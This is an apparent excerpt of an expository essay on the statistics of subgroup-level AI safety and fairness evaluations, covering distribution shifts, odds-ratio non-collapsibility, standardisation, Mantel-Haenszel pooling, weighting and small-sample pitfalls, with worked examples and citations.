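Audits often split results by sex, race or another feature of the people affected, and treat a gap in accuracy as evidence of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to show how this inference can be wrong. The paper studies models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, so its results apply more directly to a filter that predicts whether a request is harmful than to a chatbot's replies.

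Pfohl and colleagues write X for the information the model receives, Y for the true outcome and A for the group. X may cause Y, as when age affects the risk of disease, or Y may cause X, as when a disease produces symptoms. They attribute differences between groups to unobserved factors that vary between them, such as living conditions, rather than to group membership itself. They distinguish four simple kinds of difference, called distribution shifts, as well as combinations of them.

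| Shift | Differs between groups | Same in all groups | Accounts for a performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (X causes Y) | How common each X is | Chance of Y for a given X | X |
| Outcome shift (X causes Y) | Chance of Y for a given X | How common each X is | Neither X nor Y |
| Label shift (Y causes X) | How common Y is | How Y shows itself in X | Y |
| Presentation shift (Y causes X) | How Y shows itself in X | How common Y is | Neither X nor Y |

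The last column is for models that do not receive the group as an input. For a filter, a higher share of harmful requests in one language would be a label shift. If people disguised harmful requests differently across languages, that would be a presentation shift.

Even the best possible predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings. Suppose that half the people in one group have a 5% risk of a disease and half have a 95% risk, while everyone in another group has a 40% risk. A model that estimates these risks exactly and predicts the likelier outcome is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. It cannot do better for the second group without more information. A worse model that was right for 60% of each group would pass a test of equal accuracy, but only because it was less accurate for the first group than it could have been.

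To find out how much of a gap some variable V accounts for, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population until V is distributed as it is in group a. They then calculate

T_a = (performance in group a) − (reweighted performance in the whole population),

with weights proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that someone with a given V belongs to the group. If T_a is zero, V accounts for the gap. In simulations with 70,000 cases for each kind of shift, the results generally matched the theory.

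The researchers also used California census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance, and compared the results across racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the personal details used to make the predictions accounted for much more of the performance gaps between groups in the income task than in the insurance task. Knowing a person's group also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same personal details had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group.

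A gap that falls to zero after controlling for another variable is not necessarily acceptable. If a filter handles long requests badly and one group writes longer requests, controlling for length could make the gap disappear, even though better training might have fixed the filter. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a gap caused by this kind of poor fit from one that would remain with the best possible model.

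Selection bias is harder to deal with because it can distort the subgroup rates themselves. In one of the team's simulations, the selected data included 80% of negative cases from both groups, but 50% of positive cases from one group and 25% from the other. Suppose a safety team receives conversations this way, with unsafe answers as the positive cases, and the true failure rate is 20% in both groups. The observed rates would be 13.5% and 7.2%. The model would seem safer for the second group only because that group's failures were less likely to reach the safety team. The safety team could not detect this from the selected conversations alone. When selection depends on both the outcome and the group, the same score can correspond to different risks for different groups in the full population, even if the predictor is the best possible for each group in the selected data. An auditor therefore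 has to know or assume how the cases were chosen.

### Describing a gap and explaining it

Despite these problems, subgroup rates are still worth publishing with the average. If a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of Zulu prompts and 2% of English ones, Zulu speakers face a greater risk whatever the reason, and the combined rate may hide it. Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlled comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup rates.

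An evaluator can describe who is harmed without a causal model, but needs cases that represent the group, accurate labels and enough data. Data is often scarce because groups defined by several attributes at once are often tiny, as *SureMap* notes. An evaluator can even describe failures by answer length, which is a mediator, as long as nobody uses the separate rates to rank models. An operator who learns that most unsafe answers are long knows where to look for them.

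Some reversals raise only descriptive questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two bags of marbles. In each bag, the big marbles are more often red than the small ones, but when someone pours both bags into a box, the small marbles are more often red. Both sets of proportions are correct, and no treatment or cause is at issue. Dong, Cai and Zhao go further in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding*, arguing that confounding cannot account for every reversal, which limits Pearl's diagnosis. Their argument matters less for choosing a model, because that choice depends on what would happen if one model replaced the other.

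Explaining a gap requires causal assumptions. The Zulu failures might come from weak Zulu training, from translated prompts that make more dangerous requests, or from a judge that misreads Zulu, and each would need a different remedy. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) reports that a single cause rarely explains a disparity across subpopulations, and that strong explanations found in small groups often fail to generalise. Its method therefore accepts an explanation only if it covers a sizeable part of the data.

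Ranking models also requires causal assumptions, but most of them hold when the evaluator gives both models the same prompts under the same conditions and counts every answer. With live traffic, the evaluator must work out why each request went to the model that answered it, and two evaluators who disagree about that can rank the models in opposite orders using the same records.

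## Why odds ratios change when subgroups are combined

When two models are tested on the same prompts, the overall difference in their failure rates stays within the range of the subgroup differences, but the overall odds ratio can fall outside the range of the subgroup odds ratios. For example, an update to a model can multiply the odds of failure by 9 in each of two subgroups but by only 5.44 when they are combined, even without confounding. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes such as safe and unsafe, gives its results as odds ratios, so readers of safety studies are likely to encounter this problem.

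### Four ways to compare two failure rates

Let q be a model's failure rate before an update and p its failure rate afterwards, both written as fractions. Then:

- Risk difference = p − q
- Risk ratio = p / q
- Odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]
- Number needed to harm = 1 / (p − q)

If an update raises the failure rate from 2% to 5%, the risk difference is 3 percentage points, the risk ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.58. The number needed to harm is about 33, meaning the update causes one extra failure for every 33 prompts on average. When a change prevents failures, doctors call the equivalent figure the number needed to treat. Both figures become infinite when the two rates are equal, so their confidence intervals are awkward to describe when the data cannot rule out a difference of zero.

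The risk ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or safe answers. In this example, failures become 2.5 times as common, but safe answers fall from 98% to 95%, a ratio of 0.97. The odds ratio for safe answers (0.39) is the inverse of the odds ratio for failures (2.58), and many statisticians regard this symmetry as an advantage.

The choice of measure also affects whether subgroups seem to differ. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a treatment for high blood pressure that cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% both in patients who started with a risk of 1.5% and in patients who started with a risk of 20%. The risk ratio was 0.6 in each group, and the odds ratios were 0.60 and 0.55. But the risk difference was 0.6 points in the first group and 8 points in the second, so doctors had to treat 167 patients in the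 first group to prevent one stroke, compared with 13 in the second. Similarly, a content filter that stops 40% of a model's failures in every language works equally well in all of them by the risk ratio, but by the risk difference it works better in the languages where the model fails most, because it prevents many more failures there.

### Which measures average correctly

A measure is collapsible if, without confounding, its overall value is always a weighted average of its subgroup values. Suppose a developer tests a model on the same prompts before and after an update. Half of the prompts are short conversations and half are long ones.

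| | Short conversations | Long conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Failure rate after | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Risk difference | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Risk ratio | 5 | 1.8 | 2.33 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.44 |
| Number needed to harm | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The prompt mix is the same before and after, so there is no confounding. The odds ratio is 9 in both subgroups, so any weighted average of the two would also be 9, but the overall odds ratio is 5.44.

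The odds ratio changes because log-odds are not a linear function of probability. Averaging the two initial failure rates on the log-odds scale gives 25%, and averaging the two later ones gives 75%. The odds ratio between 25% and 75% is 9. But the overall failure rates are ordinary averages of the percentages, 30% and 70%, which are closer together, so the odds ratio between them is smaller.

The risk difference is the simplest measure to combine, because its weights are just the prompt mix. The risk ratio is collapsible too, but it needs other weights. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2017), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, prove that the right weight for a subgroup is its share of the cases that would have occurred without the treatment. Here, those cases are the failures before the update. Short conversations produced 10 of every 60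 such failures and long ones produced 50, so the overall risk ratio is

(1/6) × 5 + (5/6) × 1.8 = 2.33.

The plain average of 5 and 1.8 is 3.4, which is much too high. The weights also change if the evaluator counts safe answers instead of failures. Before the update, short conversations produced 90 of every 140 safe answers, so their weight would be 9/14 instead of 1/6.

The number needed to harm looks collapsible in the table only because it is the same in both subgroups. Colnet and colleagues show that in the stroke example, averaging the two groups' numbers, weighted by their shares of patients, gives 85, while the correct overall number is 22. An evaluator should average the risk differences and then take the inverse.

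### How this differs from confounding

In 1999, Sander Greenland, James Robins and Judea Pearl argued that confounding and non-collapsibility are distinct, although researchers had often treated them as the same. Confounding is a fault in a comparison and can distort any of the four measures, whereas non-collapsibility comes from the formula for the odds ratio and remains even in a perfectly fair test with unlimited data.

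Huitfeldt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of collapsibility. The first concerns associations, which compare the people who received a treatment with the people who did not. Whether an association is collapsible depends partly on how the two groups differ. The second concerns causal effects, which compare what would happen if everyone received the treatment with what would happen if nobody did. Both sides of that comparison involve the same population, so collapsibility depends only on the formula for the measure. Under this definition, the risk difference is collapsible even when the subgroups are defined by a confounder. It may still be impossible to work out the right weights for combining the subgroups from the data. For the risk ratio, the weights depend on what would have happened to treated people without treatment, which can be worked out only if the subgroups account for all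 the confounding.

Some analysts look for confounding by adding a variable to a regression and checking whether the result changes. Kenah (2023) warns in *Rothman diagrams* that this method can wrongly suggest confounding when the result is an odds ratio. In the example above, adding conversation length to a logistic regression would raise the odds ratio from 5.44 to 9, even though length is not a confounder. The risk difference is a better guide. In the earlier example of models A and B, the overall risk difference was far outside the range of the subgroup differences, which can only happen when the two models have different mixes of subgroups.

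Kenah explains non-collapsibility by plotting each subgroup's failure rate under one condition against its failure rate under the other. If both conditions have the same mix of two subgroups, the overall result lies on the straight line between the subgroups' points, and the mix determines where. Points with a risk difference of 40 percentage points also form a straight line, so combining two subgroups with that difference gives the same difference overall. Points with an odds ratio of 9 instead form a curve that bulges away from the diagonal, where the two failure rates are equal and the odds ratio is 1. A straight line between two points on that curve passes closer to the diagonal, so the combined odds ratio is between 1 and 9.

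### How large the gap can be

Non-collapsibility alone moves the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it. An odds ratio is above 1 whenever the failure rate has risen, and if the mix of prompts is the same in both sets of results, a rise in every subgroup means a rise overall. A reversal must therefore have another cause.

According to Kenah, the gap between the subgroup and overall odds ratios is large only when the subgroup odds ratio is far from 1 and the subgroups have very different risks. In data on women in Newcastle upon Tyne, for example, about 12% of non-smokers under 65 died over 20 years, compared with 85% of older non-smokers. The estimated odds ratio for death among smokers compared with non-smokers, assuming it was the same in both age groups, was 1.54. In a population split about evenly between the two age groups, the overall odds ratio would be only 1.23. If the non-smokers'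 risks had been 20% and 30%, it would have been 1.53, almost the same as in the subgroups.

The gap also nearly disappears when failures are rare, because the odds ratio is then close to the risk ratio. If failure rates double from 1% to 2% in one subgroup and from 2% to 4% in another, the odds ratios are 2.02 and 2.04, and the overall odds ratio is 2.03. The problem is therefore worse on deliberately difficult tests than in ordinary use. On those tests, a model may fail on most prompts of one type and few of another.

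### When subgroups disagree, the scale can decide the sign

A more serious problem arises when a change helps one subgroup and harms another. Suppose an update lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% on requests about weapons and raises it from 50% to 60% on requests for medical advice. If the test has equal numbers of each, the overall failure rate rises from 25.5% to 30.05%. The two odds ratios are 0.099 and 1.5. Their logarithms are −2.31 and 0.41, with a mean of −0.95, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.39. An evaluator who averaged the log odds ratios would therefore conclude that the update had cut the odds of failure by 61%, even though the rise in the overall failure rate suggests that the model had become less safe.

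Both calculations are correct, but they weight the changes differently. For every 1,000 prompts of each type, the update prevents 9 failures on weapons and adds 100 on medical advice. The average failure rate weights every failure equally, while the mean log odds ratio gives a large weight to a tenfold reduction, however few failures it prevents. An evaluator might reasonably care more about weapons, and if each weapons failure did more than about 11 times as much harm as each medical one, the update would be an improvement. But that judgment should rest on an estimate of harm, which the log odds ratio doesn't include.

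The mean log odds ratio is also unstable when failures are rare. With 1,000 weapons prompts, a failure rate of 0.1% is one failure. A second failure would change the mean from −0.95 to −0.61, and zero failures would make it minus infinity. Neither would much affect the change in the overall failure rate.

The signs disagree because the effect differs between subgroups and the analyst averaged on the log-odds scale, not because odds ratios are non-collapsible. The overall odds ratio, calculated from the overall failure rates, is 1.26, which correctly shows an increase. Risk ratios can mislead in the same way if the analyst weights them equally. Their plain average here is 0.65, but their average with the weights that Huitfeldt and colleagues derive is 1.18, the true overall ratio.

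### Two odds ratios from one safety study

A safety study offers a real case in which two odds ratios for the same comparison differ. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work on a task. Tested directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. Inside a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and then combines the answers, the figure was 68.6%. These rates imply an odds ratio for a safe answer of

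(0.686 / 0.314) / (0.759 / 0.241) = 0.69.

The study's logistic regression, however, gives 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.68.

The regression and the overall rates use the same answers, but only the regression adjusts for model and benchmark. It has a separate term for each of the six models and each of the four benchmarks, so its odds ratio compares the two set-ups for a given model on a given benchmark. Either confounding or non-collapsibility could therefore explain the gap between the two figures.

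Confounding can have played only a small part, because the study was designed to test every model on the same cases in every set-up. Gringras later excluded 2,696 of the 62,808 records. These included all 2,000 of the Gemini model's answers on one benchmark, 500 from each set-up, so removing them left the set-ups equally matched. Removing the other 696 could have made the mix of models and test cases differ slightly between set-ups, but they were only 1.1% of the total.

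Non-collapsibility predicts roughly the observed gap between the subgroup odds ratio (0.64) and the overall odds ratio (0.69). When an effect is the same in all subgroups and not too large, the logarithm of the overall odds ratio is roughly the logarithm of the subgroup odds ratio multiplied by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the subgroups account for. Gringras puts the share for benchmarks at 15.1%. Since 0.849 × ln 0.64 = −0.379, the predicted overall odds ratio is 0.68. Including differences between the six models, which this calculation leaves out, would bring the prediction closer to 0.69.

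The standard method of fitting a logistic regression chooses coefficients so that the predicted number of safe answers in each set-up equals the actual number. If the set-ups have identical mixes, the average predicted probabilities are then 75.9% and 68.6%, which give an odds ratio of 0.69. This also shows that non-collapsibility explains nearly all of the gap, so the two odds ratios do not contradict each other.

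Neither odds ratio describes every benchmark. The regression assumes that the odds ratio is the same on all of them, but the rates for map-reduce imply an odds ratio of about 0.35 on TruthfulQA and almost exactly 1 on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### What follows for regressions and item response models

Odds ratios from regressions that adjust for different things are not directly comparable. With identical data on the same scaffold, a study that adjusts for benchmark could report 0.64 while one that doesn't reports 0.69. The more precisely a regression accounts for how hard the prompts are, the further its odds ratio usually moves from 1. Gringras originally planned a regression with a separate baseline for each test case. If cases within a benchmark varied much in difficulty, that model would probably have given an odds ratio below 0.64, even though the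 scaffold was no more harmful. Mantel-Haenszel pooling, a common way to combine odds ratios from subgroups, also estimates the odds ratio within subgroups, so it would give 9 in the example of short and long conversations.

The mismatch can also lead to wrong predictions. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (van Amsterdam and Ranganath, 2023) describes medical tools that apply the odds ratio from a clinical trial to a patient's own risk. Trials often report the overall odds ratio, but the tools need the odds ratio for patients with given characteristics. A developer who applied the overall odds ratio of 5.44 to each type of conversation would make the same mistake. They would predict failure rates after the update of 38% for short conversations and 84% for long ones, when the true rates are 50% and 90%. The error is greatest when patients'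 risks vary widely, which is also when individual predictions are most useful.

Item response models raise the same problem. They come from educational testing and give each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version, the log odds that model i answers item j safely are

log [p / (1 − p)] = θᵢ − bⱼ,

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The difference between two models' abilities is then a log odds ratio for any single item. If the difference is 1, the better model has 2.72 times the odds of a safe answer on every item.

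The same gap in ability between two models can produce different gaps in their scores, depending on the test items. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of answering each item safely, the stronger one has a 73% chance. If the weaker model instead has an 88% chance on half of the items and a 12% chance on the rest, it still scores 50% overall, but the stronger one scores only 61%. The stronger model therefore leads by 23 points on the first test and 11 on the second, so an evaluator cannot tell from the models' abilities alone how many failures the stronger one would prevent.

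More flexible models give each subgroup its own effect and may summarise the effects by their mean on the log-odds scale. That mean can have the opposite sign to the change in the overall failure rate, as in the weapons and medical advice example. A logistic regression with a single odds ratio cannot make this error on a shared test. Because its average predictions match the actual failure rates, its odds ratio for failure is above 1 only if the overall failure rate has risen. But it hides the disagreement between the subgroups.

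Analysts can keep any of these models and still report a result in failure rates. van Amsterdam and Ranganath describe the calculation. The analyst uses the fitted model to predict the probability of failure for every test case under the first condition, then for every case under the second, and averages each set. For n cases with features xᵢ and predicted probabilities g(t, xᵢ), the overall rate under condition t is

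p̄ₜ = (1/n) Σ g(t, xᵢ).

The analyst can calculate any of the four measures from the two averages. Huitfeldt and colleagues point out that averaging the rates first avoids the question of collapsibility, because the analyst never has to average the odds ratios themselves. The analyst must still state the prompt mix. If short conversations made up 90% of the test instead of half, the overall odds ratio for the update would be 7.21 instead of 5.44, while the risk difference would still be 40 points.

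## Methods for adjusting and combining subgroup results

Combining results from several subgroups into a single comparison requires deciding how much weight to give each subgroup. With standardisation, the analyst chooses these weights explicitly, whereas with some of the other common methods they depend on the sizes of the test samples.

### Direct standardisation

The evaluator calculates each model's failure rate in each subgroup, chooses a target mix, and averages every model's rates with that mix. If the target mix gives the subgroups shares s₁, s₂ and so on, which add up to 1, a model's standardised failure rate is

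H_s = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + s_K p_K.

Models A and B from the earlier example had combined failure rates of 16.2% and 6.6%, because A answered 800 adversarial prompts and B only 200. With a mix of half plain and half adversarial prompts, the rates become

- A: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%
- B: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 25% = 13.5%

A now comes out 3 points safer, which agrees with the results in both subgroups.

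Standardisation removes the bias from unequal mixes, but not the uncertainty from small samples. The standard error of a standardised rate is the square root of Σ sₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ, so a subgroup with few prompts but a large share of the standard mix adds a lot of uncertainty. Half of B's score now comes from 200 adversarial prompts. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so it is still unclear which model is safer on this mix. If each model had answered 500 prompts of each type and failed at the same rates, the interval would have run from 0.3 to 5.7 points.

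The method also works only if every model's test includes every subgroup in the target mix, and it adjusts only for the features that define the subgroups. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it to correct a benchmark whose questions a program had rewritten in different writing styles. Rewriting failed more often at some levels of difficulty than at others, so the remaining questions might have been too easy. The researchers sorted the original questions into ten groups by all the models' average score on each question, then restored each group's original share.

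Dividing answers into subgroups can also make an overall estimate more precise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combined a few human labels with many labels from a judge model. They grouped the answers by the judge's confidence, estimated the failure rate in each group, and averaged the rates, weighting each group by its share of the answers. The mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative they tried, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

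### Choosing the target mix

Here the mix affects only the size of A's lead over B, but in the earlier example of English and Zulu prompts it determined which model did better.

Equal weights are simple and keep rare subgroups visible. But the combined score then depends on how the designers drew the categories, since splitting one category in two doubles its influence.

Weighting each subgroup's failure rate by its expected share of use estimates how often users will meet a failure. If 95% of requests are plain, A's standardised failure rate is 1.95% and B's is 3.15%. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) explains that such a score assumes the test covers every kind of request that occurs in use, and that requests with the same recorded features fail equally often in the test and in use. Real attackers could easily break the second assumption by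 writing harder prompts than the benchmark's.

When a model runs in many products, its developer has no single pattern of use to target. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes publishing the ordinary average, a measure of spread across domains, and separate scores weighted by use in each of a few typical settings.

An evaluator can also weight failures by severity. If cₖ is the harm that one failure does in subgroup k, the expected harm per prompt is Σ sₖcₖpₖ. Suppose a failure on an adversarial prompt does ten times as much harm as one on a plain prompt, and 95% of requests are plain. For every 1,000 requests, A's expected harm then equals that of 109.5 failures on plain prompts, and B's equals that of 144. Adversarial prompts make up 5% of the requests but account for 91% of A's expected harm. The weighted result measures harm rather than how often a model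 fails, so readers also need the unweighted failure rates.

Calculating the overall score with several subgroup mixes shows whether the choice of mix matters. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) did this for 15 models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects. The models' scores changed with the mix, but their ranking did not. This is some evidence that rankings on knowledge tests don't depend on the mix, but safety tests would need to be checked separately.

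### Mantel-Haenszel pooling

In 1959, Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a way to combine the odds ratios from several subgroups. For each subgroup k, let aₖ and bₖ be the numbers of unsafe and safe answers from model A, let cₖ and dₖ be the same for model B, and let nₖ be the total. The pooled odds ratio is

OR_MH = Σ(aₖdₖ/nₖ) / Σ(bₖcₖ/nₖ).

| | A unsafe (a) | A safe (b) | B unsafe (c) | B safe (d) | ad/n | bc/n | Odds ratio |
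|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 198 | 16 | 784 | 1.568 | 3.168 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial | 160 | 640 | 50 | 150 | 24.000 | 32.000 | 0.75 |
| Sum | | | | | 25.568 | 35.168 | 0.73 |

Ignoring the subgroups gives an odds ratio of 2.74, which makes A look far worse. The pooled odds ratio of 0.73 correctly favours A. It is close to the odds ratio for the adversarial subgroup because nearly all the failures are in that subgroup. Using the pooled figure as a summary assumes that the true odds ratio is the same in every subgroup. If the true odds ratios differ, the pooled figure is an average of the subgroup results with weights that nobody chose deliberately.

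A version for the risk difference averages the subgroup differences with weights that depend on the sample sizes:

RD_MH = Σ wₖ(p_Aₖ − p_Bₖ) / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = n_Aₖn_Bₖ/nₖ.

Here both weights are 200 × 800 / 1,000 = 160, so the result is −3 points, the same as with the 50/50 mix. The weights are equal only because of the sample sizes. If each model had answered 1,000 plain prompts and 100 adversarial ones, the weights would have been 500 and 50, and the result would have described a mix with 91% plain prompts.

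According to *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026), this estimate remains a meaningful average even when the difference varies between subgroups. The usual formula for its uncertainty treats the mix of subgroups as fixed. An analyst who wants to generalise beyond the sample should use a newer formula that allows for chance variation in the mix.

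The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test asks whether the pooled difference could be due to chance. Let mₖ be the total number of failures in subgroup k. If the models were equally safe there, A would account for eₖ = n_Aₖmₖ/nₖ of those failures on average. The test statistic is

χ² = [Σ(aₖ − eₖ)]² / Σ Vₖ, where Vₖ = n_Aₖn_Bₖmₖ(nₖ − mₖ) / [nₖ²(nₖ − 1)].

A was expected to fail 3.6 times on plain prompts and 168 times on adversarial ones. It failed 2 and 160 times, which is 9.6 fewer failures in total. The variances are 2.83 and 26.57, so χ² = 9.6² / 29.40 = 3.13. With one degree of freedom, p is about 0.08. This is weak evidence in favour of A, consistent with the confidence interval.

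The test requires independent answers and a reasonable amount of data overall, but individual subgroups can be small. When both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can treat each prompt as a subgroup of two answers. The calculation then reduces to the McNemar test, which OpenAI used to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor.

In education, examiners use Mantel-Haenszel methods to find questions that favour one group of students over another of equal ability. Stewart and colleagues applied the idea to 398 HarmBench items, comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse and checked whether models in the same band but from different developers passed each item equally often. To account for testing many items at once, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no developer differences and based their cut-off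 on the largest value in each set.

Thirteen items exceeded the cut-off. The team then matched the models on separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, and only one item still exceeded it. Most of the apparent differences between developers therefore depended on matching by a single score that mixed the three kinds of request. But Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate scores come from the same items under test, so matching on them may have removed some real differences.

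### Effects that cancel

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test adds up each subgroup's deviation from its expected failure count and then squares the sum, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose an update lowers the failure rate from 30% to 20% in English and raises it from 20% to 30% in Zulu, with 1,000 prompts in each language before and after. The deviations add up to zero, so χ² = 0, although each change is far too large to attribute to chance.

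A test of heterogeneity catches this. Let Dₖ be the risk difference in subgroup k, vₖ its sampling variance, and D̄ the average of the differences weighted by 1/vₖ. Cochran's statistic is

Q = Σ (Dₖ − D̄)² / vₖ.

If the true difference is the same in all K subgroups, Q averages about K − 1. For the update, Q is 54, compared with about 1 expected from chance alone, so the update's effect clearly differed between the two languages.

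For models A and B, Q is 1.3 (p = 0.25), so we cannot tell from these data whether A's lead differs between plain and adversarial prompts. Heterogeneity tests often miss real differences when subgroups are small, so a non-significant result is a poor reason to publish only the pooled figure. The test result can also depend on the measure used, as in the earlier stroke example.

Textbooks usually present the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test as a test of a common odds ratio, which would make it hard to interpret when effects differ across subgroups. Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, interprets it more broadly. When both treatment groups have the same mix of subgroups, the sum that the test statistic squares is proportional to the average risk difference, with each subgroup weighted by its share of the sample. The test can therefore assess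 whether the average difference is zero, even if some subgroups benefit and others are harmed. On that reading, χ² = 0 for the update correctly indicates no average difference in the sample, but it doesn't rule out harm to particular subgroups.

This reading is safe only when the two groups are equally large. Glimm considers four equal subgroups with a response rate of 30% without treatment. With treatment, the rate is 55% in two of them and 5% in the other two, so the average effect is zero and a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. The actual false alarm rate is 5% if half the patients receive the treatment, but about 2.5% if 10% receive it and about 8.7% if 90% do. An evaluator comparing two models can avoid the problem by collecting the same number of answers from each model in every subgroup.

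Glimm also simulated less extreme trials with 100 or 200 patients, some of which had subgroups of only a few people. The test's one-sided false alarm rate was between 2.30% and 2.62%, against a target of 2.5%. The rate for a common alternative, which estimates the variance separately for each treatment in each subgroup, reached 4.03%.

### Weighting individual answers

Inverse probability weighting reaches the same goal by giving each answer a weight. Suppose that the 2,000 prompts for A and B were live requests, and that the operator sent 20% of plain requests and 80% of adversarial ones to A. Each of A's plain answers then stands for 1/0.2 = 5 requests, and each of its adversarial answers for 1/0.8 = 1.25. A's weighted failures are

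2 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 210 out of 2,000, or 10.5%.

For B, the same calculation gives 16 × 1.25 + 50 × 5 = 270, or 13.5%. These are the standardised rates for a 50/50 mix, the mix across all requests. When the subgroups are the only features in the analysis, the two methods always agree.

Weighting is more useful when requests differ in too many ways to fit in a table. The analyst can use features such as language, length and topic to estimate the probability that each request goes to A. But the method corrects only for the routing factors that the operator recorded, and it becomes unstable when some probabilities are close to zero. If A received 1% of some type of request, each of those answers would count 100 times, and one failure could dominate the result. Even in the milder example above, the 1,000 answers from each model give only about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

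The same weights can correct for how reviewers selected the cases. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) examined 2,000 sentences used to test a word list that detects grievance, a possible warning sign of violence. The word list had picked half the sentences. The other half were sentences that the list scored near zero, although they were labeled "random".

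Tian and Rizoiu argue that a score pooled over such an arbitrary mixture does not estimate any well-defined quantity. To describe the whole population, the analyst must reweight by each sentence's chance of selection or draw a truly random sample. Raters found signs of grievance or related themes in 34% of the old set and 12.9% of a new random sample. Part of that gap may arise because raters of the old set saw single sentences without the surrounding post.

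### What a small subgroup can show

A subgroup with no observed failures may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent prompts is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. Seeing no failures in 50 prompts therefore rules out only rates above about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 1% with the same confidence, an evaluator would need about 300 prompts without a failure.

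Asking the same questions again adds less information than asking new ones. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) collected three answers from each model in each scenario. Accounting for the similarity of repeated answers made its confidence intervals about 1.4 times as wide as they would have been if all answers were treated as independent, which is roughly the effect of losing half the data.

Zero failures also cause problems for logistic regression, because the log odds of a zero rate are minus infinity. *Lumen-bench* (2026) studied 30 models that use software tools, and its regression had to leave out three that had no harmful outcomes. The odds ratios come from 174,928 observations of the other 27 models, so they do not describe the three with the best record. The study instead bases its claims about language on paired differences for each model, which remain defined when a rate is zero.

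Statisticians can stabilise the regression with a penalty that keeps its coefficients finite. Schnuerch and colleagues tested this and other methods on simulated trials with 30 to 150 patients. Several methods that standardise regression predictions gave too many false alarms in the smallest trials. Penalised and more robust versions gave fewer but were also less likely to detect a real effect. The Mantel-Haenszel test did not give too many false alarms.

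Evaluators have little guidance on these choices. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) lists the lack of guidance for evaluations with fewer than 100 cases as one of the field's main gaps.

### Worst-subgroup scores

Some benchmarks grade a model by its worst subgroup, as MLCommons did with hazard categories. This prevents masking, but it rewards luck and punishes detailed testing. Suppose a model truly fails on 2% of prompts in each of 20 subgroups, and the evaluator tests 50 prompts in each. A given subgroup has a 7.8% chance of showing three or more failures, which is a rate of at least 6%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

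1 − (1 − 0.078)²⁰ ≈ 80%.

The worst subgroup shows a failure rate of 6.4% on average, more than three times the true rate. With 500 prompts per subgroup, it would show about 3.3%. A developer that tested 20 small subgroups could therefore report a worse score than a competitor that tested five large ones, even if the two models were equally safe.

Measures of spread have the same bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, and every measure of spread it considered overstated the true differences in performance. The slides of an *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) give a correction for the variance, attributed to the statistician William Cochran (1954). The analyst subtracts the average sampling variance of the subgroup rates from the variance between them and sets any negative result to zero. In the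 example with 20 subgroups, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2 points between subgroups that are really identical.

The worst subgroup's score has no equally simple correction, but the evaluator can test that subgroup again on new prompts. If its high failure rate was mostly due to chance, the new rate will usually be lower.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms. If an evaluator tests 20 unaffected subgroups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is as high as 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each subgroup is tested at the 0.25% level. With 50 prompts, a subgroup must then show at least six failures (12%) before the evaluator can conclude that its true rate is above 2%. A subgroup that truly fails 10% of the time reaches six failures in only 38% of tests, so for serious harms the better remedy is to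 use more prompts.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between any of the 190 pairs of models after correcting for multiple comparisons, even though the models' average safety across ten domains varied widely. The analysis compared these averages without matching results by domain, so the large differences between easy and hard domains probably hid some real differences between models.

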